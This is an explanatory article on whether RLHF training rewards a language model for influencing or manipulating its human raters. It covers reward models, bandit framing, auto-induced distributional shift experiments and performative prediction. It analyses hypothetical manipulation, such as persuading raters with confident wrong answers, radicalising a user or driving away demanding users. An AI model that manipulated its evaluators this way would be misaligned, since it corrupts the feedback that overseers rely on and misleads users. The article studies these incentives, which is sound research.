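# Does RLHF give a model an incentive to influence its evaluators?

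## How RLHF works and why it is called a contextual bandit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can write down a rule for one, such as answering open-ended questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two research groups that independently proposed learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards in 2011. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train agents on Atari games, with a person choosing between pairs of short clips of play. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and it became widely known in 2022 through ChatGPT.

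In RLHF, a response's score ultimately comes from the judgement of evaluators (paid raters, users or AI judges) who have read it. Reading a response can change an evaluator, so training might reward a model for influencing its evaluators as well as for answering their questions. Whether it does depends on what the training process scores and what a response can change.

### From comparisons to a score

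The standard RLHF pipeline for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which simply continued whatever text it received, and hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank responses. It first used supervised training on about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers, with the example answers, to teach GPT-3 to respond to instructions. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine responses yield 36.

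Reinforcement learning needs a number for every new response, and no team of contractors could read them all. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single score. The bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is that item's share of their combined strength. If the strengths are exponentials of a score $r$, then

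$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A response that scores one point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

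For each recorded comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the reward model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. If the model puts the chosen response one point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it puts it one point behind, 1.31. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this loss from maximum likelihood: minimising it means finding the scores under which the raters' recorded choices are most probable. Truth and usefulness enter only so far as they moved the raters, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of cases.

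### Maximising the score

In the last step the reward model stands in for the contractors. The training algorithm draws a prompt, the model in training generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the model. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

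$D$ is the collection of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from $D$ and the policy's responses to them. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The logarithm is positive for responses that training has made more likely, and its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the copy. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift towards text that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is only an approximation and is least reliable on text far from what it was trained on.

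This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert also derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the ideal policy is the old policy reweighted by reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and one response scores 0.2 points above another. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The formula doesn't include the cause of the gap, so a response that leads by 0.2 because it is correct gains as much as one that leads by 0.2 because raters like long answers.

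Developers move a model toward this optimum with a policy gradient, a training rule that makes outputs more likely in proportion to the reward they received. Ouyang and colleagues used a variant called proximal policy optimization (PPO). DeepSeek trained its R1 model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

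Two related methods avoid this loop. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for $r$ expresses the reward as $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself, which developers can minimise on a stored set of comparisons without sampling from the policy. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It draws N responses to a user's question and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Both methods still rely on evaluators' choices to determine which responses count as better.

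Developers have since added to the 2022 recipe. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats RLHF as one component of "post-training", alongside reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether an answer is right. For several recent open models, the developer trains specialist models separately, then finally trains a single student model to reproduce their skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten each. The leading American companies disclose far less. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, as undisclosed, so outsiders can only guess how much of the models' behaviour comes from human ratings.

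### One prompt, one response, one reward

A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine. A gambler who faces a row of them picks one arm, sees what it pays, and never learns what the others would have paid. In a *contextual* bandit the gambler also gets some information before each choice. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, define the problem by four things: a set of contexts $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a distribution $\rho$ from which the contexts come. A policy $\pi$ is worth the average reward it collects:

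$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s,a)\big]$$

The policy determines the actions in this average but does not affect $\rho$, so its action in one context does not change the probabilities for the next context.

RLHF closely fits the definition of a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, the whole response is one action, and the episode ends after the reward model scores the response, with that score as the reward. Ouyang and colleagues describe their PPO setup as "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt and expects a response", then returns a reward and ends the episode. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025), earlier researchers who tuned machine translation systems on user feedback also treated a full translated sentence as a single action. Kaufmann and colleagues note that *dueling* bandit is the stricter term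 when the feedback compares two responses, but "contextual bandit" is adequate once a reward model scores responses one at a time.

The bandit lies between two more familiar kinds of learning, and the difference is in how far an output's effects reach.

| Setting | What the output can change | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised prediction | The size of its own error | The stored correct answer and the next example |
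| Contextual bandit | The reward for this action | The next context |
| Multi-step reinforcement learning | The reward now and the next state, and so later rewards | The rules by which the environment responds |

When a model predicts the next word of a stored sentence, its prediction doesn't change the sentence. But when a thermostat that learns by reinforcement switches the heater on, the room is warmer at the next reading. The thermostat can therefore gain more reward overall from an action that earns nothing at once but leads to a better state later. In a bandit, actions don't affect later inputs, so giving up reward now never increases reward later. For example, a policy that answered one prompt badly to get easier prompts afterwards would lose reward on the first and gain none on the rest.

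### Each token as an action

Many papers instead describe the same training as a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical framework for multi-step reinforcement learning. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Each token changes the next state, so under this description RLHF might seem to belong in the last row of the table.

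The algebra shows otherwise. In any MDP the probability of a complete episode is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each change of state. Here a change of state consists of adding the chosen token to the text, which happens with probability one. Those factors drop out, leaving

$$\rho(x)\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

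where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. This is the bandit's probability of drawing prompt $x$ and giving response $y$. The rewards match as well. As *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) sets out, the usual implementation charges the KL penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the last one. RLHF normally applies no discount to later rewards, so these amounts simply add up, and their sum is the bracket in the objective above.

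The prompt distribution $\rho(x)$ is the first factor of the product in both versions, and it does not depend on the policy. Tokens change the state only within a response. When the response ends, the next prompt comes from the same distribution.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of description matters. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, call the token-level process a degenerate MDP. They argue that when a checker marks each answer right or wrong, GRPO amounts to a form of supervised training on the model's own filtered answers. In their experiments on arithmetic and mathematics problems, the simpler method performed comparably. Their conclusion requires extra assumptions, including that the KL term can be dropped and that every token in a response receives equal credit, neither of which is needed to treat RLHF as a bandit. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024)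 defends the token-level description because it reflects how the model writes and allows separate rewards for separate tokens. The dispute is about which tokens should get credit for a good score, and neither position changes where the prompts come from.

The equivalence holds only while the policy's own tokens are all that enters the episode after the prompt. An agent that runs code or searches the web receives results that depend on its actions, and a chatbot trained on multi-turn episodes receives user replies that depend on what it said. Lambert counts tool use and web browsing as genuinely sequential decisions. Developers may also retrain the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, a loop that Ouyang and colleagues allowed for in 2022.

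### What an incentive is

A training set-up contains an incentive for some behaviour if a policy that showed more of it would earn a higher expected reward. The term describes the objective and does not imply that the model has desires or represents its evaluators. For example, if raters tend to prefer longer answers, RLHF contains an incentive for length, and a policy can become long-winded without representing what raters prefer.

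An incentive can also point away from what the designers intended. Ji and colleagues discuss a common model of human ratings in which the observed rating is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Delta_{(s,a)} + \epsilon$$

The first term is the true reward, the second is the rater's bias on this particular prompt and response, and the third is random noise. Averaging over many ratings removes the noise but not the bias. A policy trained on these ratings is therefore rewarded for responses with a high $\Delta$, just as it is for good ones. If the bias is large enough that a worse response is rated above a better one, collecting more ratings of the same kind will not reveal the mistake.

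Kaufmann and colleagues report two concerns from the debate over RLHF. A model may learn to exploit errors that evaluators already make in their judgements, which leaves the evaluators unchanged. It may also have an incentive to change the evaluators by manipulating them, so that their feedback becomes easier to satisfy.

In a contextual bandit, the model's output cannot change later prompts, so the model cannot gain reward through those prompts by influencing the evaluator. Training might still reward such influence through the rating of the current response, since a human rater gives that rating just after reading the response.

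## Does the model's output change the prompts it is trained on?

An influence incentive exists when a policy can raise its expected reward by changing the evaluator's beliefs, preferences or state. One way to look for such an incentive is to check whether the policy's outputs change the distribution of inputs it receives later in training, which is called state-distribution dependence. Such a policy can give up reward now to get easier inputs later. For example, a homework chatbot that learns continuously from its users' ratings might get more reward over a year by driving away students who ask hard questions. Its unhelpful answers to them would get low ratings, but the students who stayed would be easier to please.

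A model that learns from a fixed file of labelled photographs has no such option. *Performative Prediction* (2023) expresses the difference in a formula. Let $\theta_0$ be the model now in use, $\theta$ a possible replacement, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the data that arise once the replacement is in use. The replacement's expected loss on those data is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_0))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_0))}_{\text{steering}}$$

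The learning term falls when the model fits current data better. The steering term falls when using the model moves the data towards cases it handles well. If the data are fixed, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta_0)$ are the same, so the steering term is zero for every model.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the distribution of its inputs. Its main example is a news recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender's accuracy can rise because it predicts better or because its users become more predictable. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, which changes who the users are. Seeing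 articles on a topic may also make a reader more interested in it, which changes what that reader clicks.

Such shifts can be welcome. A collision-warning system, for example, changes its own data by helping drivers avoid the crashes it predicts. The recommender is a problem because its designers wanted better predictions about their existing readers, but its accuracy score also rises if the readership becomes easier to predict.

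*Performative Prediction* (2020) formalised a closely related effect at about the same time, with examples such as traffic forecasts that alter traffic. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how researchers in that field look for algorithms whose models do well on the data those models bring about. Krueger and colleagues had nearly the opposite aim, which was to stop a model from improving its score by changing the data when its designers would object.

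"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The model *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, if some readers are easier for a news recommender to predict than others, an incentive to drive the others away is present. The incentive stays hidden if the learning algorithm never connects a recommendation with who visits the next day. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, for instance because it is too hard to work out which articles drive those readers away.

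The distinction matters because developers often hide incentives without removing them. Any supervised model would score better by memorising its test set, so developers keep the test set out of training. A later change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

### A game against one's own last move

A model may fail to pursue an incentive that its algorithm reveals because it lacks capacity or data, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence about which incentives are hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed "unit tests", a programmer's term for small checks of a single function, using tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals.

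In the reinforcement learning test, a policy plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Each round it cooperates (C) or defects (D), and its reward is

$$R_t = \mathbb{1}[a_{t-1} = \text{C}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[a_t = \text{C}] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $a_t$ is the move in round $t$ and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero if it is false. That gives four possible rewards:

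| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating, but it also puts the policy in the upper row next round, where every reward is one point lower. A policy that always defects averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0.

Which move is better depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight that training gives to reward one round later. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's reward by 1, so it is the better move only if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero. A learner that counts only immediate reward should then defect every time, which passes the test. Cooperating fails the test because it means the learner has given up reward now to get a better state later.

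A companion test covers supervised learning. The model predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next round's error.

### How the hidden incentive came out

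Ordinary training passed both tests. Gradient descent learned to predict values near zero, and a policy gradient with $\gamma = 0$ learned to defect. The policy gradient credits each move only with the reward from the same round, so cooperating never receives credit for the better round that follows.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT), a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate during training. PBT trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to the settings of every copy. The copies still learned only from immediate reward, and PBT compared them only on their reward in the last round of each interval. Even so, the copies often cooperated when the population was large and the intervals were short.

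This happened even with intervals of a single round, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues illustrate the other part of the explanation with five copies that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT replaces a second copy with it. In the next round the original defector earns −1/2, the lowest score in the group, because it defected the round before. A round later both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so PBT now selects against defection. PBT favours cooperators here without adding up rewards over time, because a policy that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, and so tends to be in a good state when PBT compares scores.

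A control experiment isolated the effect of the horizon, $T$. The outer loop used a policy gradient on the summed reward of the last $T$ rounds. This also produced cooperation, but only when $T$ was greater than one.

Q-learning failed even without an outer loop. The algorithm estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. With a discount of zero, the estimate is the average immediate reward. If both rows of the table were equally common for each action, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its last action tries each action mainly in one row. It cooperates mainly after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and defects mainly after defecting, when the reward is −1/2. The estimates can therefore end up almost equal, although defecting gives a higher reward in every round.

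In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot, the Q-learner went on cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Ten of a larger set of 30 runs failed this way, and the failure persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000. It occurred only with a contrived start, in which they gave the learner an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set its first state to cooperation. Without that start, the learner always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that a discount of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often Q-learning would go wrong in practice. The usual RLHF algorithms, PPO and GRPO, are policy-gradient methods, which passed the test.

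### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then leaves the better state to the next learner. Under PBT, this puts the cooperating learner at a disadvantage because it raises a competitor's score. Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in both tests, although with ten learners and one-round intervals, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time.

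Context swapping failed in a more realistic setting, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommending an article made that type of user more interested in its topic, and users' loyalty to the service rose or fell with their interest in the top article. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks to predict clicks, with and without PBT. With PBT, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. At accuracies above 60%, networks trained with PBT caused more of this shift than equally accurate networks trained without it, but at low accuracies they caused less. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the simulated audiences drift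 apart, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next.

In the simulation, adding selection among models increased the shift, even with the same measure of performance. This is evidence about the training method. It can't show that real recommenders change their users, because the simulation was built so that recommendations do. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's settings. The pattern held when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

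### One RLHF run with fixed prompts

In an RLHF run like InstructGPT's, the policy's answers don't affect later prompts, so the steering term is zero for prompts, as it is for the file of photographs.

The cooperate/defect game shows what this changes. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy cooperates in any round. In the original game its average reward is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - 1)$$

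which rises with $p$, so the incentive to cooperate is present even if training hides it. Now suppose that chance picks the row of the table, with a fixed probability $q$ of the better one, as a prompt collection would. The average reward becomes

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which falls as $p$ rises. Cooperating costs half a point and buys nothing, over any horizon. The incentive is absent, which is a stronger guarantee than being hidden, because no change of learning algorithm can reveal a benefit that doesn't exist.

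The guarantee depends on how developers choose prompts. Some might save computation by dropping prompts on which the policy already scores well. The policy's outputs would then affect which prompts remain, and a policy that did slightly worse on easy prompts would keep more of them. This would create an incentive to do worse on those prompts, but a policy gradient that credits each response only with its own score would not train the policy to act on it. Outputs can also affect later training if developers retrain the reward model between rounds.

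### Choosing between checkpoints by their ratings

Before releasing a model, developers try several training settings, save checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training), and choose between them, often with the help of human ratings. That choice is an outer loop around the training algorithm, and in Krueger and colleagues' experiments an outer loop revealed the hidden incentive.

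The behavior that the outer loop selects for depends on how developers collect the ratings. If each checkpoint answers the same list of prompts, and the raters have seen none of the model's earlier answers, no answer can affect the conditions under which a later one is scored. The outer loop then adds selection for whatever raises individual ratings, including influence on the rater during the rating itself, but not for influence on later ratings.

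A trial on live users, by contrast, can favour a checkpoint for its effect on later prompts. If developers give each checkpoint its own group of users for a month and compare average ratings, the early answers affect which users remain in week four and what they ask. The month's average includes those effects, much as the summed reward did in the control experiment with $T$ greater than one. A checkpoint that drove away demanding users could therefore win the comparison, even if every step of its training had counted only single ratings. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility for recommenders in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, where they suggest that repeatedly retraining and tuning systems built for short-term measures might favour long-term manipulation if it increases company profits.

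It is unclear how strong this selection would be. PBT copies the models' parameters as well as their settings, many times in one run, and Krueger and colleagues tried populations of up to 1,000. A developer who compares ten checkpoints once applies much less selection pressure. Krueger and colleagues' learners were also tiny (the game's policy has a single parameter), so we can't be confident that the results apply to language models. Developers could reduce the risk by assigning each conversation, rather than each user, to a random checkpoint. As with context swapping, any lasting change in a user would then benefit all the checkpoints about equally.

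### What a short horizon leaves in place

Krueger and colleagues argue for short-sighted training on the grounds that a shift in the distribution can improve only later performance, so a learner that ignores later performance has no reason to cause one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems (2022)* argues that long horizons give a recommender a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

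Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept part of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A policy trained on episodes of fewer than $N$ steps can't carry out an influence plan that takes $N$ steps. A short horizon can also leave too little time for influence to increase total reward. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy post −100, but once it has changed him, he rates each later one 100. Influencing him is the best policy only when the horizon is longer than two steps.

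Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that shortening a recommender's horizon can strengthen some influence incentives even as it removes others. A sensational headline gets a click immediately but disappoints the reader afterwards, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to eliminate all influence incentives.

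The unit tests can't detect the clickbait kind of influence, where an output affects how it is itself scored, because neither set-up includes it. In the cooperate/defect game, a move affects the state only in the following round, and in the simulated recommender, an article changes a user's interests only after the click. If the half-point advantage of defecting came entirely from misleading the person who awards the points, a learner with $\gamma = 0$ would still defect and therefore pass the test.

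*MONA* (2025) proposes short-sighted training as a safeguard against strategies that take several steps. Carroll and colleagues list RLHF for language models among the short-horizon methods and warn that such methods can still reward influence. A confident wrong answer that persuades a rater gets its high rating within a single step, so training can reinforce it even with a horizon of one step.

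## Does the model's output change the target it is scored against?

The second candidate mark of an influence incentive is an output-dependent target, meaning that the model's output changes the label or judgement used to score it. For example, a rater may not know which answer to a question is right until a response persuades them, and they then score the response using the belief it gave them. A check for state-distribution dependence would miss this effect because the prompts have not changed.

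### What has to change

Every bandit reward varies with the action, so that variation can't show that the action changes the target. Suppose a model guesses the height of a 300-metre tower, and its reward is minus the squared error. A guess of 290 gives a reward of −100 and a guess of 300 gives 0, but the tower is 300 metres tall either way, so the guess changes only the error.

To make the distinction precise, write the reward as

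$$R = S(y, T)$$

where $y$ is the output, $T$ is the target and $S$ is a fixed rule for comparing them. The target is output-dependent if, for the same prompt $x$, some pair of outputs $y$ and $y'$ would lead to different distributions of $T$:

$$P(T \mid x, \text{do}(y)) \neq P(T \mid x, \text{do}(y'))$$

The notation $\text{do}(y)$ means that someone sets the output to $y$, so any change that follows is an effect of the output. This excludes correlations that have another cause. For instance, obscure questions may attract both long answers and harsh raters, even though longer answers don't make raters harsher.

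The 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* defines a "decoupled" risk, which scores one model on the data that results from deploying another. The equivalent check in RLHF is to have a rater read response A and then score response B. Suppose the rater is asked to judge answers about the capital of Australia, where A is a fluent paragraph arguing for Sydney and B is "Canberra". If reading A lowers the rater's score for B, A has changed the target. A program that compares answers with a stored key would give B the same score whatever it had processed before.

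The answer depends partly on how the target is defined. If the target is the complete list of ratings the evaluator would give to every possible response, it exists before any response arrives, so no response changes it. The problem is then an ordinary contextual bandit with a fixed reward function. *Performative Prediction* notes that any problem in which predictions influence their target can be recast as a contextual bandit, but that doing so loses much of the problem's distinctive structure. Knowing that RLHF is a bandit therefore doesn't settle whether it rewards influence. That depends on whether the reward function involves something separate from the score, such as an event or a belief, that the output changes.

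### A forecast that affects the event

The simplest case is a forecast. Someone announces a probability $p$ that an event will happen, and their loss is the squared error: $(1-p)^2$ if it happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. If the event has probability $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the forecast's inaccuracy. The second is the event's unpredictability, which is greatest when $q$ is 0.5. If $q$ is fixed at 0.5, the second term is 0.25 for every forecast, so the best forecast is 0.5. Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. That guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event.

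Now suppose the forecast does change the event's probability. The event might be a charity appeal reaching its goal, where donors prefer to back appeals they expect to succeed. Let $q = 0.1 + 0.8p$, where $p$ is the forecast and $q$ is the appeal's chance of success once the forecast is public. A forecast of 0 leaves the appeal with a 10% chance, and a forecast of 1 raises that to 90%. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the resulting probability, which happens only at 0.5.

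| Forecast $p$ | Resulting probability $q$ | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Substituting for $q$ gives a loss of $0.1 + 0.6p(1-p)$, which is highest at 0.5, the only accurate forecast. A forecast of 0 or 1 is wrong by ten percentage points, but it makes the appeal's outcome much easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it.

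The forecaster in the example makes one forecast and receives one score. The forecast doesn't affect which events come up later, so there is no state-distribution dependence, but the forecaster can still improve the score by changing the world.

### How far the best forecast strays from the truth

The numbers above are chosen to make the effect large. *Performative Prediction* gives a milder example with a coin. A feature $X$ is either +1 or −1, a model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The last term is the forecast's influence on the coin. The self-consistent value of $\theta$ is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, but the lowest-loss value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and $X$ is +1, the self-consistent forecast is 75%. The lowest-loss forecast is 83%, although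 the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a different scoring rule could remove the problem. For every strictly proper rule, they constructed a case in which exactly one forecast is self-consistent and another forecast scores better. They also proved that if the relation between forecast and event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

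For events with two outcomes, some scoring rules can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules are hard to use because the stakes have to vary enormously across the range of probabilities. An error near two-thirds might cost a human expert millions of dollars, while the same error near one-half might cost only a few cents. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

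Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases in which the probabilities of five outcomes depended linearly on the forecast. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities. They describe errors above 5–10% as common in this toy setting, but the simulation doesn't measure how much influence real forecasts have.

Self-consistency doesn't remove every concern either. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Their expected squared errors are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so 10% and 90% score equally well, although a 10% forecast probably means a calm week and a 90% forecast means a probable bank failure. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative,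 Social Events* that accurate forecasts of social events are always achievable, however the forecasts influence the data, but also showed that such forecasts are often undesirable.

### Holding the label constant

Whether a learner moves towards the extremes depends on how its training rule assigns credit. The derivative of the expected loss in the charity example has two parts:

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \underbrace{2(p-q)}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{0.8\,(1-2p)}_{\text{influence on the event}}$$

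The accuracy part of the derivative treats the event's probability, $q$, as a constant. The influence part comes from the forecast's effect on $q$. At a forecast of 0.7, $q$ is 0.66, so the accuracy part is 0.08 and the influence part is −0.32. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the accuracy part alone would lower the forecast, but the full derivative, −0.24, raises it.

Ordinary supervised training uses only the accuracy part. The training code records a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it didn't, then computes the gradient as if that label would have been the same for any forecast. Programmers call this a stop-gradient because the calculation ignores the forecast's effect on the label. Repeated small steps then move the forecast to 0.5. If a developer instead retrains the forecaster fully on each round's results, each new forecast equals the last round's $q$. Starting from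 0.9, the forecasts run 0.82, 0.756, 0.705 and on towards 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that updates of this kind converge to a nearby self-consistent forecast if the forecast's influence is weak enough. Otherwise, the updates may not settle. In an example from *Performative Prediction*, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below one-half, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

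A policy gradient includes both parts without needing the formula for $q$, because the losses it observes already include the forecast's effect on the event. Suppose it tries forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8. Their average losses are 0.244 and 0.196, so 0.8 becomes more likely, and further updates move the forecast towards 1. If the forecast started below one-half, it would go to 0. Oesterheld and colleagues draw the same contrast, and add that Q-learning would also end at the best-scoring forecast.

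This matters for RLHF, which normally uses policy gradients. A discount of zero removes the benefits of later rounds from a policy gradient, as in the unit tests, but there is no comparable way to remove an effect on the current rating.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that competition can weaken the incentive. In a prediction market with many small traders, the public forecast is a weighted average, so a single trader barely affects the event and scores best by being accurate. When an RLHF rater reads and scores a single response, competition does not weaken the incentive in this way, because that response may be the rater's main source of information about the answer.

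### Inputs and targets together

Inputs and targets can each be fixed or output-dependent, which gives four combinations.

| | Fixed target | Output-dependent target |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed inputs** | Supervised learning: stored examples with stored labels | Single-turn RLHF: prompts from a fixed collection, and a rater who has read the response |
| **Output-dependent inputs** | On-policy distillation: text that the model wrote, and a frozen teacher that grades it | Multi-turn reinforcement learning on user ratings: the user's replies and ratings both depend on what the model wrote |

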